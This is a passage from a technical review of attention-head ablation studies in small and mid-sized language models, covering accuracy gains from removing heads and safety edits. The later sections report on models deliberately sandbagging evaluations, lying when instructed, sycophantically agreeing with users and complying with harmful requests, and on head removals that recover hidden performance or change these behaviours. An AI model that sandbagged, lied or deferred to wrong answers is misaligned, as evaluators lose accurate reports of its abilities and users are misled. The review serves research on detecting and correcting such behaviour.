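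The families' training differs in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. Liu found the copying habit in the base versions of all three models, so it predates instruction tuning, although the base Llama showed it only when given four solved examples. Tuning strengthened the habit in Gemma, but the head removals used only the tuned versions, so they can't show whether tuning concentrated the skill in fewer heads.

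The ranking method is probably the most important factor in the five-head comparison. Llama's top five heads each put between 25% and 38% of their attention on the right answer, while Gemma's put between 10% and 15% on it, so attention to the answer is a weaker guide to which heads matter in Gemma. In Qwen, Liu also ranked heads by their effect. Liu gave the model a solution with its steps shuffled, then replaced one head's output with its output on the ordered solution. Only 6 of the top 20 heads by effect were also in the top 20 by attention. Replacing L0H8's output alone in this way raised accuracy from 69.3% to 81.3%. Single heads can have a clear effect in Qwen, at least on shuffled solutions, and a ranking by attention can miss them.

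These studies can't separate the explanations because the three models differ in head count, head width, grouping, depth, normalisation and training data, and no experiment varies one of these alone. Doing so would require training matched models from scratch. An easier comparison would rank the heads in each existing model by measured effect and remove the same share from each, replacing their outputs with zeros in one run and averages in another. It would also remove many random sets of heads for comparison. Running the four general tests on the resulting models would show whether the families lose different amounts of general capability, which Liu's readout test can't show.

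### Models with fewer attention layers

All three models in Liu's comparison have attention heads in every layer. Some newer designs, called hybrids, keep standard attention in only some layers and use recurrent or convolutional units in the rest. Those units have no attention heads, so a hybrid has fewer heads than its size suggests. If a model with Qwen2.5-1.5B's dimensions kept attention in 7 of its 28 layers, it would have 84 heads instead of 336, and removing five would take out 6.0% of them. Qwen's readout fell to 22% when it lost the same share of its heads.

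It is unclear whether a hybrid would be equally fragile. It may rely more on its remaining heads to retrieve exact words from earlier in the text, which recurrent layers do poorly. But the recurrent layers could also do some of what heads do in models without such layers. Bick and colleagues' result for Zamba2-7B, a larger hybrid, suggests that a hybrid's performance on letter-scored tests, at least, can depend on very few heads.

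## Heads whose removal raises accuracy

Removing heads sometimes improves a score. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) searched for sets of up to three heads whose removal raises accuracy on arithmetic, the programming test MBPP, BoolQ or HellaSwag. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B.

### Searching on one set of questions, testing on another

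For each benchmark, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter used a discovery set to choose which heads to remove and a test set to measure the gain in accuracy. The two sets shared no questions. They first screened single heads, then tried combinations.

1. Zero each head alone and run the discovery set. This takes 672 runs for Llama-3.2-3B and 576 for each of the other models.
2. Keep the ten heads whose removal gives the highest accuracy.
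3. Remove every pair and every trio of those ten, which makes 165 combinations.
4. Choose the best single head, pair or trio. If two sets gain equally, prefer the one that turns fewer right answers wrong.
5. Fix that choice, then run the intact and ablated models on the test set.

The search needs a separate test set because it picks the best of hundreds of removals. Suppose no head has a real effect on accuracy, but removing any one of them changes 40 of 2,000 answers, each as likely to improve as to worsen. A typical removal would shift the score by about 6 questions in either direction. The best of 672 removals would gain about 20 questions, or 1 point, by chance, and that gain would vanish on new questions.

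An earlier study by a different group, *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025), lacks this protection. It removed single heads from four models and compared their scores on 500 competition mathematics problems. Removing L15H0 from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. That category has only 38 problems, so if the figure means percentage points, the gain is about six problems. With 48 heads and seven categories to choose from, a gain of that size could easily be luck.

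The search can also miss sets of heads whose removal would raise accuracy. If removing a head helps only when another is removed with it, that head may not reach the top ten, so a failed search wouldn't prove that no such set exists.

### Twelve gains and how many questions they represent

All twelve combinations of model and task improved on the test set.

| Model | Task | Intact | Ablated | Gain, points | Test questions | Net questions gained |
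|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Arithmetic | 70.4 | 83.5 | 13.1 | 1,000 | 131 |
| | BoolQ | 82.6 | 84.9 | 2.4 | 3,270 | 77 |
| | HellaSwag | 75.8 | 77.1 | 1.3 | 10,042 | 130 |
| | MBPP | 50.4 | 52.0 | 1.6 | 500 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Arithmetic | 89.5 | 90.9 | 1.4 | 1,000 | 14 |
| | BoolQ | 80.2 | 82.4 | 2.1 | 3,270 | 70 |
| | HellaSwag | 75.0 | 76.7 | 1.6 | 10,042 | 164 |
| | MBPP | 60.4 | 62.2 | 1.8 | 500 | 9 |
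| Llama-3.2-3B | Arithmetic | 68.0 | 74.3 | 6.3 | 1,000 | 63 |
| | BoolQ | 78.7 | 81.3 | 2.5 | 3,270 | 83 |
| | HellaSwag | 71.6 | 73.8 | 2.1 | 10,042 | 215 |
| | MBPP | 47.8 | 53.0 | 5.2 | 500 | 26 |

SmolLM3 had the largest gain, 13.1 points on arithmetic, which cut its errors on that test by 44%. The three smallest net gains could be noise. Qwen answered 14 more arithmetic questions correctly and solved 9 more programming problems, and SmolLM3 solved 8 more programming problems.

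Whether these gains are noise depends on how many answers changed in total. If 14 of Qwen's arithmetic answers went from wrong to right and none went the other way, chance would almost never produce the result. If 40 improved and 26 worsened, the net gain would still be 14, but chance would produce a difference that large about one time in nine. On MBPP, SmolLM3's gain of 8 is convincing only if about 12 or fewer of the 500 programs changed between passing and failing. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter don't report these changes for the test sets, so readers can't run the paired test needed to judge such small differences.

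The other nine gains are hard to attribute to chance. The least secure is Llama's gain of 26 MBPP problems, but for chance to explain even that, about a third of the programs would have to have flipped between passing and failing. For Qwen's gain of 70 BoolQ answers, 38% of the answers would have to have flipped.

### What a higher score may mean

The test questions are new, but they come from the same benchmark as the discovery questions, so a removal can raise accuracy on both sets because of a quirk they share. In BoolQ, for example, most of the scored answers are yes. If an intact model answers no slightly too often, a removal that makes it answer yes more often will raise the score without improving its reading comprehension. A breakdown of the answers into yes and no would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't give one.

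The testing set-up also affects the score. The intact Qwen2.5-3B scored 6.8 points higher on MBPP than it did in Bair and colleagues' tests, a difference almost four times the 1.8-point gain from removing heads.

The mix of questions can even determine whether a removal counts as a gain. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) zeroed heads in StarCoder2, a family of programming models, and tested each model on 1,000 predictions that the intact model got right and 1,000 that it got wrong. Removing a few selected heads from the 3-billion-parameter version gained up to 112 correct predictions on one task, but removing many made performance collapse.

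Testing equal numbers of right and wrong predictions makes the gains from removing a head look larger than they would be in ordinary use. Suppose removing a head corrects 150 of 1,000 wrong predictions and spoils 40 of 1,000 right ones, a net gain of 110. If the model is normally right 80% of the time, the same rates would correct 30 predictions in every 1,000 and spoil 32, a net loss of 2.

Nguyen, Bair and Kolter avoid this problem by using each benchmark's ordinary mix of questions, but they don't list the heads they removed or compare them with random heads. They also acknowledge they haven't established whether a different discovery sample would lead to the same heads or similar gains.

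### Why training might leave such heads in place

These heads are surprising because training should weaken anything that makes a model's predictions worse. A possible explanation, from Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, is that a head can harm one task while helping another. They demonstrate this in a small mathematical model that learns two tasks.

The inputs are three features, U, V and W, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. In task A, the model sees U and V, and the right answer is bV, so it should ignore U. In task B, it sees U and W, and the right answer is aU + cW, so it needs U. Here a, b and c are fixed positive numbers. The model predicts w₀U + w₁V + w₂W, with any missing feature counted as zero, and its average squared errors are

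error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

Training can set w₁ to b and w₂ to c, which suits both tasks. But the best value of w₀ is 0 for task A and a for task B. The tasks count equally, so the best compromise is a/2, which leaves an error of a²/4 on each. The table shows the case a = 2.

| | Weight on U | Error on A | Error on B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
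| Without the head that carries U | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Removing the head gives the model perfect accuracy on task A but quadruples its error on task B. Average performance gets worse because the intact model was already the best available compromise between the two tasks.

This works only if a single head carries U. Each weight is the sum of contributions from the model's three heads, so U could be spread across all of them. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter prove that training from small enough random starting values almost always puts nearly all of each feature's weight in one head. A head's contribution to a feature is roughly the product of four parameters, one each from its Q, K, V and O matrices. Each parameter grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other three and to the remaining error. Growth is therefore very slow at first and then sudden, and the head with the most favourable starting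 values is the first to grow quickly. As it reduces the error towards zero, the other heads stop growing.

Each feature is equally likely to be in any of the three heads, independently of the others. The chance that U's head carries neither V nor W is therefore 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and removing the head then has exactly the effects in the table. If the head also carries W, removing it still gives perfect accuracy on task A but lowers accuracy on task B further.

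Nguyen, Bair and Kolter don't claim that this explains the gains in real language models. The small model receives ready-made features and can only add them up with fixed weights. It can't use W's absence in task A to identify the task. A language model can read its prompt, so it may be able to use a feature in one task and ignore it in another.

Some evidence suggests that similar conflicts occur in real models. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, studied multilingual models, whose performance in each language declines as they learn more languages. Removing the heads Held and Yang identified as causing this interference improved performance in a target language by up to 24.7%.

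### Causal head gating

Another way to find harmful heads is to adjust all of a model's heads together. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and learns the gates that make the right text most probable.

A gate near 1 is ambiguous, because the head may be useful or may simply make no difference. Nam and colleagues therefore add a small pressure on the gates and minimise

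loss = −Σ log P(right text | prompt, G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(Gₕ)

G is the full set of gates, and Gₕ is the gate of head h. σ⁻¹ increases as a gate opens, within fixed limits, so a positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative λ pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues first learn the gates with λ at zero, then continue from those gates twice, once with a positive λ and once with a negative λ.

| Type of head | Gate when pushed towards 1 | Gate when pushed towards 0 | Expected effect of removal |
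|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | Little change |

Nam and colleagues did this ten times, with different random seeds, for each of three tasks in Llama-3.2-1B, the base and instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, and Llama 3.1 8B. About 53% of heads were facilitating for mathematics, compared with 26% for syntax and 27% for commonsense questions. As expected, removing the highest-scoring interfering heads raised the probability of the right text. They tested this with the learned gates in place, so the result doesn't show what removing the same heads from the unmodified model would do.

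Few heads were interfering in every run, as the figures for the small models show.

| Interfering heads, % in all ten runs / in at least one | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.2 / 57.2 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 0.0 / 56.1 |
| Commonsense | 0.0 / 41.0 | 0.0 / 52.4 | 0.0 / 55.7 |
| Mathematics | 0.4 / 26.0 | 1.3 / 13.8 | 0.1 / 47.2 |

In the instruction-tuned 3B model, nearly half the heads interfered with mathematics in at least one run, but only one of the 672 did so in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head may help or interfere depending on which other heads are active. This is consistent with the gains that Nguyen, Bair and Kolter found in the same model, because they removed each set with every other head working normally. But those gains may not last if more heads are removed. If a developer removes a trio to raise accuracy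 and later removes another head for safety, the benefit of removing the trio could shrink, or its removal could start to lower accuracy.

The variation between runs is also a problem for anyone who uses the method to edit a model. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it to find heads that support confident wrong answers in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The paper reports that removing about six to eight heads improved the calibration of the models' confidence and maintained accuracy on five multiple-choice tests. But the heads were typically chosen using fewer than 50 questions, a small sample when results vary this much.

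### Gains on one test and losses on another

If the two-task model describes what happens in real models, a removal that helps one task should harm another. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter didn't test this in the language models. They report each removal's effect only on the task it was chosen for, even in their appendices. Running each of the twelve ablated models on the other three tasks would have taken only 36 more runs. SmolLM3 gained 13.1 points in arithmetic but may have lost points in reading or programming.

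Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, found that removing heads from small models can improve text prediction while reducing word-for-word recall of training data. They learned on-off gates for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2-XL to find heads it could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text, then zeroed 729 of its 1,200 heads. On separate Wikipedia text, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 10.08 to 9.16. But the number of training passages it continued word for word from a 16-token prompt fell from 5,590 to 315. Pythia-2.8B showed the same pattern after losing 396 of its 1,024 heads.

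Removing 729 random heads from GPT-2-XL raised its perplexity to 146.82, so the choice of heads mattered. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro wanted to reduce memorisation, which can expose private or copyrighted text. But reduced memorisation would be damage to someone who needs the model to quote a legal text exactly, and the improved perplexity would not show this damage.

Side effects can occur even when the search is designed to prevent them. Nam and colleagues learned gates for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B that stop it from inferring a task from examples but are meant to preserve its ability to follow a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. When the sixth was forming plurals, accuracy with examples fell from 98% to zero, as intended, but accuracy with instructions also fell, from 98% to 21%. The ability to follow instructions was largely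 preserved on only three of the six tasks.

A gain on one benchmark therefore doesn't show that removing heads does no harm on others. The same caution applies to the MMLU gains reported in some work on reducing bias. In an average over several tests, a gain of 2.5 points on BoolQ would cancel a loss of 2.5 points on MMLU. A clear gain in accuracy is a reason to run more tests, since it shows that the removed heads affect more than the behaviour the developer wanted to suppress.

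## What head removal has cost when done for safety

Researchers have removed or weakened attention heads to make models refuse harmful requests, rely less on stereotypes, stop lying and reveal abilities they were hiding. Another experiment removed heads that keep a model from agreeing with users' mistakes, which made the model worse. These five studies measured changes in behaviour in detail, but most tested general ability only lightly, and only two included small models.

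| Target behaviour | Models | Small models | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Reasoning models, 7 billion parameters and up | None | Zeroing up to 3% of heads |
| Social bias | Llama 1B, 3B and 8B, Aya 8B, Qwen 32B | Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | Scaling heads down, then fine-tuning |
| Lying | Llama 3.1 8B | None | Zeroing 12 of 1,024 heads (1.2%) |
| Sycophancy | Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-32B | Gemma-2-2B | Zeroing 13 of 208 heads (6.3%) in Gemma |
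| Sandbagging | GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral 24B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B | None | Zeroing selected heads at the last prompt token only |

### Refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied why some comply with harmful requests even though their internal state during the working predicts a refusal. They trained a probe on the last layer's residual stream to estimate how likely a model was to refuse. In poorly protected models, the estimate rose during the working, levelled off, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that marks the end of the working.

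To find the heads responsible, they took what each head adds to the residual stream at those tokens, cₕ, and fed it to the probe on its own:

score of head h = w · cₕ + b

Here w and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. A low score means the head pushes the model towards complying. Only a few heads had very low scores, and most were in the deeper layers.

Zeroing 3% of heads brought the share of harmful responses below 10%. With all heads intact, two of the poorly protected models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, gave harmful responses to 31% and 32% of the requests in the JailbreakBench test. The 3% most likely refers to all heads, or about 31 of the 1,024 in the 8B model. The paper's wording could also mean 3% of an already small group of heads, but Yin and colleagues used 1%, 3% and 10% as cut-offs for deciding which heads belong to that group.

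The paper also reports scores on ARC-Challenge and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Those scores are for a different remedy, retraining the whole model on examples of safe behaviour, so they don't measure the effect of removing heads.

| Accuracy, 8B / 7B model | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 42.7 / 45.4 | 40.7 / 41.8 |
| Retrained on 700 selected examples | 41.7 / 44.7 | 41.4 / 41.2 |
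| Retrained on all 40,000 or so examples | 40.7 / 42.9 | 41.3 / 39.9 |

Retraining on the selected examples lowered scores by at most 1 point on either test. Yin and colleagues do not report these scores for the models with heads removed, so the effect of the removal on capability is unknown.

They warn that removing many heads can make a model stop producing sensible text, so they had models write responses only after removing 1% or 3% of heads. At 10%, they measured only the probe's estimate, which more than doubled. They also rescaled the outputs after each removal to keep their size stable.

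The risk of collapse makes the drop in harmful responses harder to interpret. A model that writes nonsense gives no harmful responses, and neither does a model that refuses every request. Yin and colleagues count every response that isn't harmful as a refusal and say they don't analyse ambiguous answers. Running the edited models on harmless requests would show whether they still answer ordinary questions.

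In the Llama 3.1 8B control, removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points, which gives a rough idea of the possible damage. The 8B reasoning model has the same architecture and lost about six times as many heads. The removal probably spared the universal heads in the first two layers, but small errors can accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. Yin and colleagues consider removal impractical, partly because of self-repair and possible damage to other tasks, and recommend retraining instead.

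### Social bias

Of the five studies, only *Toward Inclusive Language Models* (Hossain, Raj and colleagues, 2025) reports standard general benchmark scores for small models. The researchers scaled heads down instead of removing them, then fine-tuned the model on 1,000 unbiased examples.

Their main bias test, BBQ, asks questions that invite a stereotype. A passage might mention a grandfather and a daughter, and the question asks which of them has a good memory. If the passage gives no evidence, the right answer is "unknown". For each question, Hossain and colleagues measured how much the passage changed the model's answer:

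context influence = Σₒ P(o | passage, question) × log [P(o | passage, question) / P(o | question)]

The sum runs over the three options. They then looked for heads whose largest attention weight rose and fell with this score across questions, and multiplied those heads' Q, K and V matrices by a factor below 1.

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It doesn't isolate bias, because it is high whenever a passage changes the answer, whether through a stereotype or real evidence. Some BBQ passages do contain the evidence needed to answer the question, so a head that correlates with the score may simply be good at using the passage.

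The published recipe also has gaps. The first token can attend only to itself, so every head has an attention weight of 1 there, and the "strongest attention weight" as defined would be 1 for every head on every text. The actual calculation must have been different. The listed settings would also weaken the most suspicious heads least, although the paper says they were weakened most. The listed numbers may be the share of each matrix that remains.

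If so, the most suspicious heads kept 30% to 50% of their original weights. Reducing Q and K to 40% each would reduce the attention scores to 16% of their original values, which spreads a head's attention much more evenly. Reducing V to 40% would also shrink the head's output. In Llama models, scaling the shared K and V matrices also affects the neighbouring heads.

Hossain and colleagues tested fine-tuning and scaling separately, so their contributions can be compared. All figures below are percentages, and lower BBQ scores are better.

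| | BBQ bias, 1B | MMLU, 1B | BBQ bias, 3B | MMLU, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 75 | 43 | 68 | 51 |
| Fine-tuning only | 62 | 49 | 54 | 56 |
| Scaling only | 55 | 51 | 48 | 57 |
| Scaling and fine-tuning | 47 | 53 | 40 | 61 |

According to the paper's summary, bias on BBQ falls by up to 37% and MMLU rises by up to 10%. The 37% is a relative change and matches only the 1B model, whose BBQ score fell from 75 to 47. The other four models improved by 38% to 44%. The MMLU gain is 10 points, which both small models achieved.

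The share of the MMLU gain due to fine-tuning depends on whether it comes before or after scaling. In the 1B model, fine-tuning added 6 of the 10 points on its own but only 2 after scaling. In the 3B model, it added 5 points on its own and 4 after scaling. Averaged over the two orders, fine-tuning accounts for 4 points of the gain in the 1B model and 4.5 in the 3B model, and scaling accounts for the rest.

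Weakening a few heads, without any further training, raised MMLU by 8 points in the 1B model and 6 in the 3B. The models may have become better at answering multiple-choice questions, which both BBQ and MMLU use, since weakening heads can't have taught them law or chemistry.

This is more plausible because the bias score is the share of questions on which the model doesn't choose the correct, unstereotyped answer, so ordinary mistakes count as bias. Guessing among three options would give a score of about 67%, and the intact 1B model scored 75%. Any change that helps the model match answers to letters would lower its bias score and raise its MMLU score. Bias also fell on two other tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, so better handling of BBQ's format is unlikely to explain the whole reduction. Results from a test scored on the text of the answers, rather than their letters, would help settle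 the question. The study also used HellaSwag, but MMLU is the only general benchmark in its main results.

These results are also weak evidence about the effect of removing the same heads completely. Hossain and colleagues list the heads most associated with bias by number, without giving their layers, and say they chose them based on behaviour across all layers. Head 29 ranks first. If they weakened head 29 in every layer of Llama-3.2-1B, the edit included the universal head L1H29. The MMLU score rose, so either weakening that head is far safer than zeroing it or the edit did not include it.

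### Lying on instruction

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, asked the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B factual questions and told it to lie. They used questions that it answers wrongly less than 10% of the time when asked normally and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. They then used a greedy search to find the heads that reduced lying most when zeroed. With 12 heads zeroed, the model told to lie gave wrong answers about as rarely as it does when asked normally.

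The lying study counts every answer other than the correct one as a lie, so a model that had collapsed into nonsense would appear to lie all the time. The edited model had to give correct answers to reach its normal error rate, which offers some protection against a misleading result. The refusal study lacks this protection because it counts nonsense as a success.

However, this shows only that the model can still answer easy questions with short answers. Huan and colleagues give an example of a longer reply after removing 20 heads. When told to invent an answer about who Jeff Bezos is, the intact model described a cook from New Orleans, and the edited model described the founder of Amazon.

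They also state that their interventions maintain performance on standard benchmarks. That claim covers both head removal and steering, in which they add a vector to the residual stream. It doesn't include a separate figure for the 12 heads, so it can't be used to calculate how much removing them reduces capability.

Removing the 12 heads could damage the model without changing its benchmark score. The heads might pass on the instruction to lie rather than produce the lie. In related experiments, Huan and colleagues found that the tokens between the user's question and the model's reply attend to words such as "lie" in layers 11 and 12, and that blocking this attention disrupts lying. A model that no longer receives the instruction would answer truthfully by default, but it might also ignore requests to write fiction, play a character or argue the other side of a debate. MMLU contains no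 such requests, so testing the edited model on a range of unusual but harmless instructions would be more informative.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, removed heads from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and made it far more sycophantic without lowering its accuracy on a factual test. Nobody would make this edit to improve a model, but it shows that an accuracy test can miss a large increase in sycophancy.

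The search used two kinds of prompt based on trivia questions. In one, the user gives an answer and asks whether it is correct. In the other, the model has to judge whether a statement is true or false. For each kind, Pandey ranked heads by how much their output at the last token depends on whether the answer is right:

importance of head h = ‖Oₕ(r̄ₕ, wrong − r̄ₕ, right)‖

Here r̄ₕ is the head's average output over about 200 prompts, before multiplication by its output matrix Oₕ, and ‖ ‖ is the length of the resulting vector. Thirteen heads were in the top 15 for both kinds of prompt, although the questions were different, compared with about one expected by chance.

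| Gemma-2-2B | Agrees with a user's wrong answer | Accuracy on true-or-false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 28% | 69% |
| Without the 13 heads | 81% | 70% |

Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge. Zeroing them shifted the model's preference for agreeing by 3.91 logits, while zeroing 13 random heads with equally large output matrices shifted it by 0.61, which supports the view that the choice of heads matters. Mean ablation also had a statistically significant effect, so the inserted zeros can't be the whole explanation. The intact model's sycophancy rate reached 52% on another set of questions in the same paper, still well below 81%.

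The accuracy result is weaker than the behavioural one. Guessing would score 50% on this test, and the intact model scored only 19 points above that. The test has a few hundred statements, so each score has a margin of error of about 5 points, and a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Pandey reports no score on MMLU or any other general benchmark. The result rules out a complete loss of factual judgement, but it doesn't show that the model keeps its general abilities after losing 6.3% of its heads.

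It is also unclear whether the edited model defers to users or just says yes more often. The second explanation is less likely because a general tendency to answer "true" would have lowered the model's accuracy on the factual test. But the two tests use different wording, and the model might say yes more often only when a user asks "Am I correct?". Measuring how often it agrees with correct answers before and after the removal would help distinguish the two explanations.

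The effect can also change direction in larger models, so a developer can't assume that an edit that reduces sycophancy in one model will do so in another. Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong answer when intact, and zeroing the 25 heads found by the same method lowered agreement by 61 points. Its factual accuracy was 50% before and after, which is no better than guessing and so can't show whether the removal did any damage. In Qwen2.5-32B, removing 30 heads lowered factual accuracy from 68.5% to 67.5%.

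Pandey also ranked heads by how their output changed when the model was told to lie. In Gemma-2-2B, 6 of the top 15 were also among the top 15 for sycophancy, and in Qwen3-8B the overlap was 25 of 34. Removing heads to stop a model from lying could therefore make it agree with more of its users' mistakes. Huan and colleagues chose their 12 heads by the effect of removing them, so those heads may not overlap in the same way, but testing for sycophancy after any such edit would take little extra work.

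### Sandbagging

A model sandbags when it deliberately performs below its ability on a test, which can hide a dangerous capability from evaluators. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) removed heads to recover the hidden performance. Their four models had 20 to 70 billion parameters, all far larger than the small models covered here.

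They told each model either to answer correctly or to underperform, then compared how its heads behaved.

1. Record every head's output at the last prompt token for 400 MMLU questions, under both instructions.
2. Measure how closely the outputs of each pair of heads vary together from question to question, and link the top 25% of pairs.
3. Use the honest answers to divide the heads into communities, groups with many links among themselves.
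4. For each head, count the links to its own community under both instructions.
5. Select the heads that lose the most links when the model underperforms, taking a proportional number from each community.
6. Zero those heads at the last prompt token, and leave them working everywhere else.

Links within communities became less common under sandbagging in all four models, regardless of which of four methods defined the communities. Rewording the honest instruction had a much smaller effect. Niyigaba and colleagues describe the number of heads removed as a percentage budget but do not give the percentage.

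Removing heads could raise a sandbagging model's score for reasons unrelated to these links, so three random-head controls test the main alternative explanations. Each control averages results over 20 random sets of heads, each the same size as the selected set.

| Control | How the random heads are drawn | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Evenly from the whole model | Removing any heads disrupts the attempt to underperform |
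| Layer-matched | The same number from each layer as in the selected set | The layers matter, but the particular heads don't |
| Degree-matched | With similar numbers of links to other heads | Removing any equally well-connected heads works |

In all 16 combinations of model and community method, the selected heads recovered more accuracy than the average of every control.

| Accuracy when told to underperform | All heads working | Random heads zeroed | Selected heads zeroed |
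|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B, MMLU | 24.3 | 22.4 | 53.0 |
| Mistral 24B, WMDP | 24.8 | 22.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral 24B, ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 14.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 27.3 | 27.1 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, WMDP | 30.3 | 28.1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC-Challenge | 17.8 | 16.9 | 81.5 |

The edited models' scores of 45% to 82% are also too high to come from guessing, which the controls don't address directly. A model that avoids right answers can score below 25% on four-option questions, so damage that made it guess would raise its score, but only to about 25%. The edited models must be using knowledge that they withheld before the edit.

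When the models were told to answer honestly, removing the selected heads lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points across the 16 combinations. A larger test on Mistral 24B used 13,228 MMLU questions and three ways of measuring the links between heads. The largest loss in that test was 0.25 points, while accuracy under sandbagging rose by 12 to 18 points. In two models, the selected heads were also active during honest answers, with outputs 9% to 22% larger than those of random heads from the same layers.

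The drop in MMLU score is small partly because the edit removes the heads only at the last prompt token. MMLU is a fair test of this edit, since the answer letter comes directly from that token. But the result doesn't predict the effect of permanently deleting the same heads, which would affect every token of a question and of a long answer.

The edit doesn't have to be permanent to serve its purpose. An evaluator can switch the heads off during a test and release the model unchanged, so users never experience the loss. The honest score still matters because, if it drops a lot, the recovered score will underestimate the model's real ability.

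### How thoroughly the studies measured cost

The studies differ more in how they measured capability than in the losses they report.

| Target behaviour | Capability evidence for the edited model | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None for head removal | Unknown |
| Social bias | MMLU in five models, two of them small | Gains of 8 and 6 points in the small models from scaling alone |
| Lying | Easy factual questions, and a general claim about benchmarks | No separate benchmark figure for the 12 heads |
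| Sycophancy | True-or-false statements | Gain of 1 point in Gemma-2-2B |
| Sandbagging | MMLU under honest instructions | At most 1.25 points, or 0.25 on the larger test |

Niyigaba and colleagues measured the performance loss most precisely, but for an edit at a single token in large models. Hossain and colleagues covered the widest range of model sizes, and their separate results for fine-tuning and scaling are unusually useful. But they weakened heads instead of removing them, and a gain on MMLU alone can't rule out losses elsewhere. Pandey fully removed heads from a small model but tested only one narrow kind of knowledge. The refusal study provides the least evidence because its general scores come from retrained models that kept all their heads.

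Niyigaba and colleagues used random-head controls to judge how much hidden accuracy the selected heads recover, and Pandey used them to judge the change in sycophancy. Neither reports how much the same random removals reduced accuracy under normal conditions, so it is unclear whether a loss of 1.25 points is typical of removing that many heads or unusually small.

The main results of these five studies don't include MMLU, HellaSwag, BoolQ or ARC-Challenge scores for a small model with heads fully removed. The closest evidence is still from Bair and colleagues, who removed five profanity heads from Llama-3.2-1B, which lowered its MMLU score by 4.1 points.

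## How to decide whether a cost is acceptable

Most of the safety studies report how far accuracy fell and leave readers to judge whether the fall matters. A developer deciding whether to release an edited model needs a rule, written down before the tests begin, because it is easy to excuse a loss in accuracy after seeing a large drop in harmful answers. One workable procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose the tests and set a non-inferiority margin for each, which is the largest acceptable loss.
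2. Run the intact and edited models on the same questions, with the same prompts and software, and save every answer.
3. Calculate each test's loss in points and as a share of the intact model's above-chance accuracy.
4. Calculate a 95% interval for each loss, and accept the edit only if every interval lies below its margin.
5. Count the flips, the answers that changed between right and wrong in either direction.
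6. Test writing, long texts, confidence and truthfulness separately.
7. Repeat the tests with random heads removed, and with another method that achieves the same safety benefit.

### Correcting for chance

Losing 5 points from an MMLU score of 49% is worse than losing 5 points from 69%, because guessing accounts for 25 points of both scores. The chance-corrected loss takes this into account:

chance-corrected loss = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance floor)

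The model at 49% is 24 points above chance, so a 5-point loss removes 21% of its above-chance accuracy. The same loss removes 11% for the model at 69%, which is 44 points above chance.

The correction is easiest to interpret for a model that has either learned an answer or picks an option at random. If it has learned a share k of the answers, it scores k + (1 − k)/4 on a four-option test. A score of 49% then corresponds to a k of 32%, and a score of 69% to a k of 59%. Losing 5 points on the test lowers k by 6.7 points for either model, which is a much larger share of the first model's total. Real models can also rule out some options without having learned the answer, so the corrected figure is approximate.

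The choice of floor matters most on BoolQ. Removing the five mathematics heads from Llama-3.2-1B lowered its BoolQ score by 1.6 points, from 69.5. This drop is 8% of its accuracy above the 50% guessing floor, but 21% of its accuracy above the 62% a model would score by always answering yes.

### Reading each test separately

Suppose an edit lowers a model's MMLU score from 49% to 25% and leaves HellaSwag, BoolQ and ARC-Challenge unchanged. The model now scores at chance on MMLU, but its average across the four tests falls by only 6 points. Removing a multiple-choice head from a small Llama has nearly this effect.

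Pooling all the questions can also hide a collapse on one test. Of the 28,526 questions in the four tests, 14,042 are from MMLU and 1,172 are from ARC-Challenge, so a 20-point fall on ARC-Challenge lowers pooled accuracy by only 0.8 points. The MMLU score can hide a collapse in one subject in the same way. Its 57 subjects average 246 questions each, so a fall from 49% to 25% in a subject of that size lowers the MMLU score by 0.4 points.

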